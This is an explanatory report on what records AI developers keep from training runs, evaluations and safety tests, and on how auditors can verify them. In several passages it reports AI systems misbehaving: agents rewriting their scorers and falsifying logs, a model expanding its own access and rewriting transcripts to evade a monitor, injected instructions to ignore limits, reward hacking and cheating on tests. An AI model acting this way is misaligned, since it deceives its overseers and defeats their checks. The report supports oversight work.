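# Preserving training, evaluation and safety-test records of frontier AI systems

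## What counts as a record and who needs it later

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that build them produce records at every step, including settings files, saved copies of partly trained models, test transcripts, scores, security alerts, and staff messages about all of these. A record is any stored trace of what a system or a person did or decided, whether a machine or a human wrote it.

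Companies have reasons not to keep every record, since storage costs money and many records contain private or dangerous material. But a record's value often becomes clear only much later, when a fault appears or an outsider questions a safety claim. To decide what to keep, companies therefore have to guess what people will ask later, which requires some idea of how a model is made and who might ask about it.

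### How a frontier model is made, and what each stage leaves behind

A model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine how it responds to an input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes model development as a series of overlapping stages. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same stages for criminal investigators and lists the traces each can leave. It leaves the stages unordered because evidence of a fault in one stage may appear in the records of another.

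Staff usually start by gathering text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. They then remove duplicates and filter out harmful content. Records from this stage can include the dataset itself, the filtering code, lists of what the filters removed, access logs from the storage servers and, where the company bought data, correspondence with the seller.

In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while software adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. One continuous process of this kind is called a training run. It leaves a configuration (the settings staff chose), the version of the code, measurements taken during the run (such as the error on data held back from training), and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at particular moments). Engineers save checkpoints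 because training is expensive and may take several attempts. Investigators can use the same files to trace how the model changed during training.

The pretrained model then goes through further training, including reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, receives a reward for a good result or a penalty for a bad one, and the software adjusts the model's weights accordingly. The reward or penalty may be based on people's preferences or on an automatic check, such as a test of whether code works. A rollout is a single attempt, including everything the model read, wrote and did. Many rollouts include a chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts. When people judge the results, their ratings are also records.

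Developers alternate between this kind of training and testing. An evaluation measures what a model can do. Safety testing looks for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and for ways around the model's safeguards. Each session produces a transcript, which is the full sequence of inputs, reasoning, outputs and tool calls. A tool call is a request by the model to run a program or open a web page. A scorer, which may be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. The score alone is of limited use later. Staeves and colleagues point out that understanding the results can depend on knowing the test procedures. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors read the raw logs of adversarial tests, including the attacks tried and the model's responses,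 as well as the benchmark scores.

Before release, the company combines the model with other software, such as content filters and a chat interface, and someone decides that the result is ready. Some models are used only inside the company. This stage produces deployment settings, risk assessments, approvals and committee minutes, and then, once people are using the system, usage logs, monitoring alerts and incident reports. Records from earlier stages still matter. For example, Gomez and colleagues propose a cryptographic check that the model in production is the same one that went through safety testing. An auditor can run that check only if the company kept a record of the tested version.

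### Logs, documentation and deletion

A log is a record that software writes automatically, entry by entry, as events happen. Documentation is a summary that people write about a model or a test. The "system card" that a company publishes alongside a new model is documentation, and so is an internal risk report. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe such documents as snapshots, often compiled by hand from internal notes and dashboards at the time of a release. That makes them readable, but whoever compiles them has to choose what goes in. Even a legal duty to log may leave much of the choice open. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events", yet, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes, it does not specify a log of an AI agent's session. (An agent is a model that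 software has equipped to carry out tasks on its own, step by step, with tools.)

Documentation can misrepresent the underlying records even when nobody lies. To check a draft risk report, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted what the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model's review found the draft largely faithful but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also noted that a Claude model is hardly independent when it reviews Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. The check depended on Anthropic having kept the messages and documents as well as the draft.

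Retention and preservation also differ. A retention period is how long a company ordinarily keeps a class of record before deleting it. A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that may matter to a foreseeable lawsuit or investigation, and it overrides the retention period. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends a similar combination for agents' activity logs, with a default storage period that the developer extends if an incident needs further investigation. It gives the example of Anthropic's policy at the time, which was to keep users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if the company detected a violation of its usage policies.

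Records are most vulnerable between an event and the moment somebody recognises it as important. Gomez and colleagues give an invented example of an audit finding in which a company's standard deletion schedule had purged key conversation data before the investigation began. A hold issued at that point would have been too late to preserve the data.

Even a record that survives may be of little use if nobody can find or understand it. Ojewale and colleagues observe that the facts about a deployment are often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, which makes it hard to put together a timeline. Staeves and colleagues consider training datasets too large for investigators to search by hand for malicious changes, and automated anomaly detection too unreliable to do it for them. Investigators can copy a checkpoint with established techniques, but Staeves and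 colleagues think no technique yet exists for working out from it what the developer intended the model to do.

### Two ways of gathering records

Central logging is the automatic recording of activity from many systems into one managed store. Its great advantage is that nobody has to notice that something is worth saving. If a coding agent deletes a file overnight and no employee sees it, a central log of tool calls would still contain the command, the time and the session. However, events reach the store only while the connection to it works. OpenAI reported that some audit log events on its developer platform were lost because a setting was missing after it split up a service in November 2025, and that it learned of the loss from a customer.

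Custodial collection starts from people. An investigator or a lawyer names custodians, meaning the people who hold or control particular records, and copies the relevant material from each one's mailbox, laptop, chat account or notebook. An email between colleagues is the ordinary case. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*, relaying the New York Times, describes a message in which two OpenAI employees warned senior managers that staff were not adequately monitoring the newest models during tests. Managers, by this account, told staff to move the tests along as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. A log of what the models did would contain none of that exchange. (A company that archives all its mail centrally would have the email too, though perhaps not the conversation in the corridor that someone noted down afterwards.)

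### Who needs the records

An engineer tracing a fault needs to be able to ask new questions about old runs. OpenAI, for example, discovered that it had accidentally graded models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Developers try to avoid this because, as Ezell and colleagues report from earlier research, penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can lead it to hide bad behaviour. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that the company found the problem by building an automatic detector and scanning previous training runs with it. Such a scan can cover only runs whose records survive in a form that software can read, with enough detail to show what information the scorer received. Developers can also use saved records to test new safeguards. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety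 checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI replayed the recorded events of a July 2026 security incident through its newer monitoring system.

An outside auditor starts from a published claim and has to work back to the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines this work as rigorous third-party evaluation and verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as a negative one. Its larger complaints were about the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed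 with the conclusion in light of other evidence.

To catch even a small error such as a miscounted answer, an auditor generally needs the individual responses, including the blanks. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* notes that the report also relied substantially on internal evaluation suites and internal monitoring, so much of the rest of its case was not public. Gomez and colleagues draw on professional auditing standards for the general rule that an auditor without a certain level of access can offer only "limited assurance" and should explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion.

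A regulator investigating an incident needs a timeline quickly. Fortune (2026) gives the EU's deadlines for providers of the riskiest general-purpose models as 15 days for a serious incident and two days for the most severe. The timeline has to show when the trouble began, when the company first had signs of it, what the system did in between, and which version was running. Clocks and identifiers have to match across systems for these details to fit together. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for these models, which asked companies to report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". Wording like that gives companies an incentive to keep poor records, because they then have less to report.

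A court deciding what a company knew needs evidence about people, and technical records provide little of it. According to Staeves and colleagues, developers largely try many training configurations and select the most successful, so an investigator cannot reliably trace a given choice back to an intention, and can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether a property was deliberate or accidental. A log entry may show that an alert went out at a certain time, but the court needs emails, meeting minutes and testimony to establish whether a manager read it, understood it and chose to go ahead. The court also needs grounds for believing that nobody has altered the material since. Tamper-evident logs help with this because they are designed so that later changes to their entries can be detected.

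### The reconstruction test

These four users want different things, but records will meet most of their needs if an independent person could use them to reconstruct what was done, what was seen and who decided.

Several sources propose versions of this test. Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to be able to reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during its work and afterwards. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) focuses on the people involved, saying that the record should name the person who relied on the model's answer and anyone with the power to reverse that decision, and should give the result.

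An invented case from Ojewale and colleagues illustrates these parts. A bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the complaint arrives months after the chatbot's launch. To establish what was done, the bank needs to know which version of the model made the recommendation, and with which instructions and settings. To establish what was seen, it needs the information available to the model, such as the customer's question and the product data it looked up, and the information available to staff at the time of approval, such as test results and known limitations. To establish who decided, it needs the name or role of the person responsible for the approval and for any emergency change afterwards.

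Someone independently reconstructing events was not there and should not have to take the word of anyone who was, including the models. *Who Can Say No?* reports that in July 2026 agents under evaluation altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. A log that an agent can rewrite does not meet that standard, however complete it looks. Ezell and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so it is weaker evidence of why the model acted than of what it wrote.

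A company can pass the test without keeping everything. Even an archive of ten thousand transcripts would fail if it didn't show who approved the release. A signed approval would also fail if the company had deleted the results the signatory was looking at.

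## What to keep from a training run

A model's finished weights contain almost no readable trace of how its developer produced them. Anyone who later wants to know why the model behaves as it does, or whether the developer trained it as described, depends on the records that staff and software saved during training. Most of these records are small, but checkpoints are large, and much of the practical difficulty is deciding how many to keep.

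### Code, settings and data

When a new model behaves oddly, engineers usually start by asking what changed since the previous one. To answer, they need the exact version of the training code, the configuration, and the versions of the software libraries and chips used. These records are tiny, but it is easy to lose the link between them and a particular run, for instance when somebody edits a setting by hand during the run. Without that link, staff can only guess why two models differ.

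Data takes more care, because a stored dataset does not by itself show which examples the model was trained on, or in what order. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on the training of two language models, describes an in-house service that mixes several data sources in set proportions, follows a planned curriculum and streams the result to the training machines. With such a service, the sequence of examples can be recovered only if the service logs what it sent or staff keep everything needed to regenerate it.

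A company also needs to trace each training example back to its source and through the filters it passed. This history, called data lineage, lets the company check whether a certain book, a customer's file or the answers to a public test were in the training data. Showing that something was not in the data is harder than showing that it was, because it requires a complete list of what the data contained.

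Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its Claude Mythos Preview model, states that the company kept public alignment tests out of training by filtering out files that contained canary strings. These are unusual sequences of characters that test authors insert so that developers can recognise the files. An auditor could check that statement against a list of what the filter removed. An auditor who had only the filter's code would have to run it again, which would be possible only if the company still had the unfiltered data.

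Staff should also write down why they set a filter where they did. If a model turns out to know more about pathogens than its developer intended, nobody can tell without those notes whether the filter failed or somebody deliberately set it loosely to keep ordinary biology in the training data.

### Seeds, hardware faults and training curves

A random seed is a number that software uses to generate random-looking choices, such as the model's initial weights and the order of its training data. It takes a few bytes to store. If the company loses it, nobody can regenerate the starting point of the run.

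Hardware faults are easier to overlook. During one run, the Laguna team found a single machine that was producing wrong arithmetic results without raising an error. The fault showed up in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training examples push the weights to change and which peaked at about a million. The same machine had been used in earlier runs, where the symptoms were subtle because the numbers passing through the network were smaller. Making that connection requires a record of which machines were used in each run, as well as the measurements from earlier runs.

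The team routinely compares hashes to catch faults. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and in practice it changes if any part of the file changes. Several copies of the model train in parallel and should hold identical weights after every update, so the software periodically hashes each copy and checks that the hashes match. If the company keeps the results, it can later show when the copies last agreed, which narrows down how much of the run a fault could have spoiled.

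Loss curves, which plot the model's error over time, are the records that engineers look at most. Together with gradient norms and similar measurements, they help show when a problem began, and they take up almost no storage. But they are averages, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that a run went as intended. A mistake in how Anthropic scored some of its models' attempts went unnoticed through the training of at least two released models, and it affected about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes of a third.

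### Checkpoints, and what they cost to store

If engineers find an unwanted behaviour in a finished model, they can test older checkpoints to find roughly when it began, then look at the data and rewards from that period. With just the first and last checkpoints, they would know only that the behaviour arose at some point during several months of training.

The full records of a training run are hard to keep because they are so large. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has one trillion weights and that a full checkpoint takes 14 bytes for each. Two bytes might hold the weight in the low-precision form that the chips compute with. The other 12 would be for the optimiser, the software that calculates how far to move each weight. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, at four bytes each, and training systems often also keep a four-byte, higher-precision copy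 of the weight. Suppose also that the run lasts 90 days and that its reinforcement learning produces a billion rollouts of 20,000 tokens (word fragments) each, stored at four bytes a token.

| What the company keeps (illustrative) | Size of each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint every hour | 14 TB | 2,160 | about 30 PB |
| Full checkpoint every day | 14 TB | 90 | 1.26 PB |
| Weights alone every day | 2 TB | 90 | 180 TB |
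| Every rollout, as text | 80 KB | 1 billion | 80 TB |

A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes and a petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes. On these figures, the text of all the rollouts takes less room than six full checkpoints. Images, the state of the simulated computers the model worked on, and the probability it gave each token would add to that. Still, a company that deletes its rollouts to save space while keeping daily checkpoints has probably got its priorities wrong. (It may have other reasons to delete them, such as private data.)

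Copies of the weights alone take a seventh of the space of a full checkpoint and are enough for testing how the model behaved on a given day. But engineers cannot use them to continue training as the original run did, because they lack the optimiser's averages. One compromise would be to save the weights daily and a full checkpoint weekly, with extra full checkpoints just before and after any change to the data or the rewards. Without the extra checkpoints, this would take about 360 TB, a little over 1% of the hourly archive.

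Moving the files also takes time. The Laguna team splits the writing of each checkpoint across all the machines that hold one copy of the model. When a run restarts, the machines holding one copy read the file and pass the weights to the others, because storage would slow down if every machine read at once.

### Reward functions and rollouts

In reinforcement learning, the reward function defines what the developer counts as success. It may be a few lines of code that run a test, or a grader, which is another language model with a prompt that specifies what to reward. If staff reword that prompt during a run, the model being trained starts learning something slightly different. The company therefore needs to keep every version of the code and prompt, the version of the grader, the dates each was in use, and the exact input the reward function received for each attempt.

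Developers normally change training environments in response to a model's behaviour. When Anthropic's staff tried Mythos Preview internally, they saw it taking destructive shortcuts and expanding its own access. The company then added several reinforcement-learning environments (tasks with their own tools and scoring) that provoked and penalised such behaviour. Anthropic says that staff built these without repeatedly checking them against its safety evaluations. Repeated checking could have produced a model that passed those evaluations without behaving better elsewhere. An outsider could confirm Anthropic's claim only with dated versions of the environments and a record of when each evaluation ran.

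Rollouts are the training data of reinforcement learning, and they exist nowhere else. They also contain events too rare to affect averages. *Модель OpenAI сама добавляла инструкции об отказе от ограничений*, an article in the Russian outlet Astera, describes 27 cases that OpenAI found while training a research model. The model inserted stray instructions into summaries it was writing of its own work for later use, and some of them proposed ignoring its usual limits. One was not to obey corporations or governments. The model didn't follow that instruction when it continued the task, and OpenAI did not use the results of this run in the final version.

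Keeping a random sample would have taken less storage, but sampling is a poor way to preserve rare events. A 1% sample would have had about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one of those 27 cases.

If a company keeps only the training rollouts that its automatic monitors flag as suspicious, it loses any bad ones that the monitors missed. Anthropic tested a key component of its own monitoring on a set of realistic reward hacks, meaning ways of earning reward without properly doing the task. The component detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. In one hack that it did not catch reliably, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. In a harder test, Mythos Preview repeatedly rewrote transcripts of detectable hacks while reading the monitor's reasoning, and got about 40% of them below the threshold. A better monitor might catch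 such cases a year later if the company still has the rollouts that the first monitor passed as harmless.

### Restarts and manual interventions

Large runs stop and restart when a machine fails or the loss suddenly jumps. Someone then goes back to an earlier checkpoint, skips a batch of data or changes the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). Staff often record this in a chat message. The record should give the time, the checkpoint from which the run resumed, what was changed, why, and who decided.

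Without a record of what happened during the run, the saved files can give a false history. The loss curve may include a stretch of training that staff later threw away, and the data service may list examples that had no effect on the final weights. In the Laguna case, training went through a short correction period after the team removed the faulty machine. Without a note of this, someone comparing checkpoints from before and after that period might well look to the data to explain the differences.

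### Why nobody can replay a large run exactly

A company that keeps only the code, data, seed and settings from a training run can't count on recreating the rest. Repeating the full run with them would usually produce different weights, and would take as much computing as the original.

Part of the reason is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them affects the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, if you start with 100,000,000, add 1 and then subtract 100,000,000, you get 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. If you subtract before adding the 1, you get 1. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the outputs of language models, explains that the order of additions often depends on how many requests a server is handling, the type of chip and the version of its software.

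These differences start tiny. *Hawkeye* (2026), on reproducing such effects in graphics chips, describes how they can accumulate over a training run until the weights and the model's behaviour differ. An auditor who repeats an honestly reported computation may therefore fail to match it bit for bit. Engineers can remove much of the variation by fixing the hardware and using software that always adds numbers in the same order. *DiFR* notes that real deployments often mix chip types and use custom code, which makes this hard.

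Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. If rounding changes one token early in a rollout, the model may write different text from there on and then train on it. A rollout may also depend on a web page that has since changed. The company can't regenerate the original rollout from a seed, so it has to save the rollout if it wants it later.

### Checking the stretch between two checkpoints

A short stretch of training is much easier to repeat than a whole run, because small differences have less time to grow. To repeat one, someone loads the checkpoint from the start of the stretch, including the optimiser's state, feeds in the recorded batches in the recorded order, and compares the result with the checkpoint from the end. A company could use this to test whether a suspect machine had damaged a past run, but researchers have mostly developed the method for outsiders who want to know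 whether a developer is lying about how it trained a model.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way for governments to verify rules on large training runs, modelled on nuclear inspections. Specialised chips would occasionally save part of the weights in their memory, or a hash of that part. The developer would keep a "training transcript" of the settings and seed, the data in order, and the intermediate checkpoints. An inspector would then re-run training steps from the transcript to test whether it led to the weights found on the chips. The re-running method came from proof of learning, an earlier scheme that let a developer show that it owned a model.

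The developer could still cheat, for example by claiming that trained weights on a chip were a random starting point. Shavit suggested that developers generate initial weights from a known procedure and a short seed, and commit to the data and settings in advance by registering a hash of them. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend that commitment to reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist until the model produces them.

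Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned part of this into tests. They judged each re-run segment by a relative error. If W₁ and W₂ are the recorded weights at the start and end of the segment, and Ŵ is where the re-run ends, the error is

‖Ŵ − W₂‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W₁‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖)

where the double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. If training moved the weights by about 100 units and the re-run ends 1 unit from the recorded result, the error is about 1%. The checker has to choose a threshold. A strict one rejects honest developers because of hardware noise, and a loose one lets some forgeries through.

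Re-running every segment would take too much computation, so Choi and colleagues added a lighter test based on memorisation. For a given piece of training data, they subtracted the model's loss on that piece from its average loss on unseen data. In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia, a family of small open models, this gap was on average largest at the checkpoint immediately after the model had trained on the data, and then faded. Made-up checkpoints, or segments in which the developer secretly skipped some of the data, don't fit this pattern. The checker only has to run the model on a small sample of data, and the researchers estimated that their methods need as little as 1.3% of the original training computation. They didn't claim that the methods would catch every attack, and they expected them to miss lies that involve only a few examples.

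Later work has kept the basic approach. The 2025 survey *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded that re-running parts of the training could verify "practically all properties of a training run", provided the developer gave the whole transcript to a data centre that both sides trusted. It estimated that weight logging on the chips themselves was still one to five years away.

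Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, compared the memorisation method with their own and found that the memorisation method could not reliably detect data the developer had secretly added. A model can show the expected memorisation of all the declared data and still have been trained on undeclared data. For safety, this is the more worrying kind of false declaration, since the undeclared data might teach the model a hidden behaviour.

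Their alternative records every update as it happens. The software stores compact fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before and after the update, along with a hash of the data, and signs each entry to tie it to the previous one. It also replays a random 1% of updates during training. In pretraining tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system slowed training by at most 19% when the work was spread over two chips. When attacks were scattered evenly through training, it was nearly certain to catch any data substitution large enough to poison a model. The guarantee holds only if the developer can't tamper with the small program that signs the entries.

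*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to reduce storage. The developer hashes the checkpoints from one pass through the data and publishes a single combined hash. A random draw then decides which segments a checker will re-run. Because the draw comes after the hash is published, the developer cannot prepare only those segments. The developer keeps the chosen segments and deletes the others. A frontier pretraining run may go through much of its data only once, so a developer would probably have to do this more often than once per pass, perhaps every day. In the trillion-weight example, a day of hourly checkpoints would take up 336 TB before the draw.

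Suppose the draw selects 30 of the 2,160 hourly segments. Storing a full checkpoint at the start of each and the weights at the end takes 480 TB in all, and re-running the segments uses about 1.4% of the original computation. If the developer falsified a tenth of the segments, and a re-run always exposes a false one, the check has about a 96% chance of catching at least one. If it falsified a single hour, the chance is 1.4%. Random checks are therefore likely to expose widespread falsification but would probably miss falsification confined to a few hours, which is a reason to keep extra checkpoints around known changes and faults.

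In published tests, none of this has been done at the scale of the largest models. Liu and Sharma's biggest model was 500 times smaller than the one in the storage example. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes an audit that could rule out serious deception by the company as a research goal that is not yet feasible. A successful re-run would confirm only that the company did what its transcript records, and it would repeat any mistake in the reward function.

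### When graders read the chain of thought

Two of the largest AI companies have each mistakenly let graders read the chain of thought as well as the answer. OpenAI's paper *monitoring monitorability* lists accidental pressure on the chain of thought as one reason to expect it to become less useful over time for spotting misbehaviour.

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI disclosed the cases its new detector had found in past training runs. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post in an online community, lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts.

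OpenAI then had to work out whether the exposure had done any harm. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft, describes the evidence in its review. OpenAI compared the rewards from graders that saw the reasoning with those from graders that didn't, and found no effect that it could easily measure. It also scored monitorability, meaning how much an observer can learn from a model's reasoning, across the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. It retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also cited experiments that had deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties the researchers tracked hadn't changed much.

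Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, estimating that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have added. The remaining concern was about effects too small for these tests to detect. For example, if GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader had marked it down only in those cases, the model might have learned to stop mentioning it without any change in its monitorability score. Those cases would make up about 15 rollouts per million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed warning signs of this general kind.

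Whether so few rollouts could matter depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which the company regards as commercially sensitive. The review guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case even a very small fraction would be a lot of training. It also notes that OpenAI staff may already have read enough rollouts to rule out the worst possibility, though nothing public establishes this. Someone with the archive could check for it by searching the early rollouts for statements that disappear from the later ones. They could also give the saved rollouts to the same grader with and without the reasoning, and measure how much the rewards differ. They would need the version of the grader that OpenAI used at the time.

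Anthropic had reported a larger exposure a month earlier. A technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, all involving graphical computer use, office work, or a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

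Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier cases, both drawn from Anthropic's own reports. In Opus 4.6, a separate error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. In Opus 4, the cause seems to have been confusion over whether the company was trying to avoid the practice. The same post praised OpenAI for apparently having kept its models' reasoning free of such pressure, but OpenAI's disclosure followed within weeks, so outsiders evidently had no good way to tell whether a company had done this.

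Redwood Research argues that the 8% error should have taken a few hours of work to find. Someone who knew what to look for and read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function received would very probably have noticed it. The chance of missing an 8% error in 100 random samples is about 1 in 4,000. That chance rises to about 22% for OpenAI's 1.5% error and 99% for an error affecting 0.01% of samples, so finding an error that rare takes an automatic scan of every sample. Redwood also suggests changing only the chain of thought in a saved rollout and seeing whether the reward changes. Each of these checks requires the full input to the reward function, which a company could easily fail to keep. Many systems might store only the resulting score.

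The effects of exposure can also pass from one model to the next. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts by earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to some that, according to Anthropic, had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research raises a similar concern about OpenAI and thinks such inherited habits could well matter more than the accidental grading. To trace these habits, a company would need to know which model wrote each batch of transcripts and whether any grader had read that model's reasoning, even for models it withdrew years ago.

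## What to keep from evaluations and safety tests

A developer has to show what its model can do and whether it is safe, and much of the evidence is test scores. A score can remain after the software that produced it is gone and the people who ran the test have left their jobs. Anyone checking the score later needs enough material to recompute it from the original run and to run the same test again.

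### The minimum record of a test

| What to keep | In enough detail to show |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which checkpoint answered, with what system prompt, reasoning setting and safety filters |
| Tasks | The exact prompts and the intended solution to each |
| Tools and surrounding software | What the model could do, and which version of the software carried out its actions |
| Limits | The tokens, time and steps allowed, and what ended each attempt |
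| Attempts | How many the testers planned, started, finished and graded |
| Environment image | A copy of the simulated computer, with its files, packages and network access |
| Scorer | Its version and instructions, and its input and verdict for each attempt |
| Transcripts | Every attempt in full, with the author of each line |
| Exclusions | Each run that does not count towards the score, the reason, and who decided |
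| Decision | Which release or safeguard decision relied on the result, and on what else |

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a setup in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. The team, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), ran Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. They gave agents ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and no limit on time or on the number of answers submitted. They also noted that the agents knew the tasks concerned cybersecurity but were not explicitly told they were being evaluated. The same model might score lower if it could submit only one answer per attempt.

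A product name does not identify a model precisely enough. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 compares it with the latest versions of older models and warns that their scores may differ slightly from those OpenAI published at launch. For agents, *Agentic process evidence* has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that answered.

Differences in the surrounding software can also look like differences between models. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common file format for test results, mentions a gap between scores that turned out to come from different harnesses. (A harness is the software that takes a model through the tasks and collects its answers.)

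Excluded runs are easy to lose because a finished table doesn't show that they are missing. *Rollout Cards* (2026) recommends publishing transcripts with the rule used to score them. Liu (2026) reports in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that the Rollout Cards project audited 50 code repositories and found none that reported failed or skipped runs. The project also found that changing the reporting rule for the same transcripts could reverse a ranking.

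### Why a score alone can mislead

Most tests of agents mark each attempt as a pass or a fail and report the share of passes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, compared hundreds of public transcripts with evaluators' reports and found that some scores were too high and others too low. Some agents that were supposed to fix software bugs had found the fix in a later version of the code. On another test, a scoring bug had caused Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance to be underestimated by 16%.

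Their main case is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They judged 25 of its 50 tasks faulty. In nine of these the expected answer conflicted with the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they dropped the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that 13 agents solved five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. That is about 10.4 tasks out of 50 before and 10 out of 25 after, so the agents had almost never solved a faulty task all five times.

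The doubling calls for some caution because the search concentrated on attempts that the benchmark had marked as failures. It could find tasks that were unfairly hard but was unlikely to find any that were too easy. The diagnosis looks fairly solid, since a team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which the search had also identified.

Transcripts also record behaviour that scores don't measure. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but the difference would matter to an airline choosing between the two models.

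Kirgis and colleagues accept in theory that the answer is to build better tests, but they doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. Liu's results suggest that even when a test is sound, the software around it can fail without anyone noticing.

Liu re-examined HAL, a public ranking of agents, using only the files its maintainers had published. On the airline test, HAL's general-purpose agent scored 13 percentage points below an agent written for that benchmark. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general agent often stopped without triggering it. HAL had therefore graded just 51% of its attempts and stored the rest as failures. Liu graded the others from the saved records, without running any model, and the gap closed to a tie. (Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged, so some of the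 new passes may reflect little skill.)

The same archive shows why a transcript needs to identify who or what produced each line. The grader checks an answer by replaying the correct actions, and in 68% of 2,334 records the software had added those actions to the list of the agent's own. In 58 records the agent had used no tools, yet the list contained the complete correct sequence.

Scorer versions matter for a similar reason. When Liu re-graded four files from another benchmark with newer software, their scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The software failed to recognise the type of agent and rebuilt the test without some of the tools, but still produced plausible-looking scores.

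Such faults are common enough to change conclusions. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 21.7% of the WebArena failures it audited were acceptable answers that the scorer had rejected. On AssistantBench, 21.7% of the audited failures came from broken tasks, for instance because a search engine no longer existed. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined 15 benchmarks and found flaws in the test procedure, such as a route to the answer, in 0% to 67% of the transcripts, depending on the sample. Five of the samples consisted of transcripts that already looked suspicious, so these percentages are not rates for whole benchmarks.

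Cheating adds to the uncertainty. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. The Decoder gives rates ranging from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them was no substitute for reading what they did. Successful cheating may be much rarer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs.

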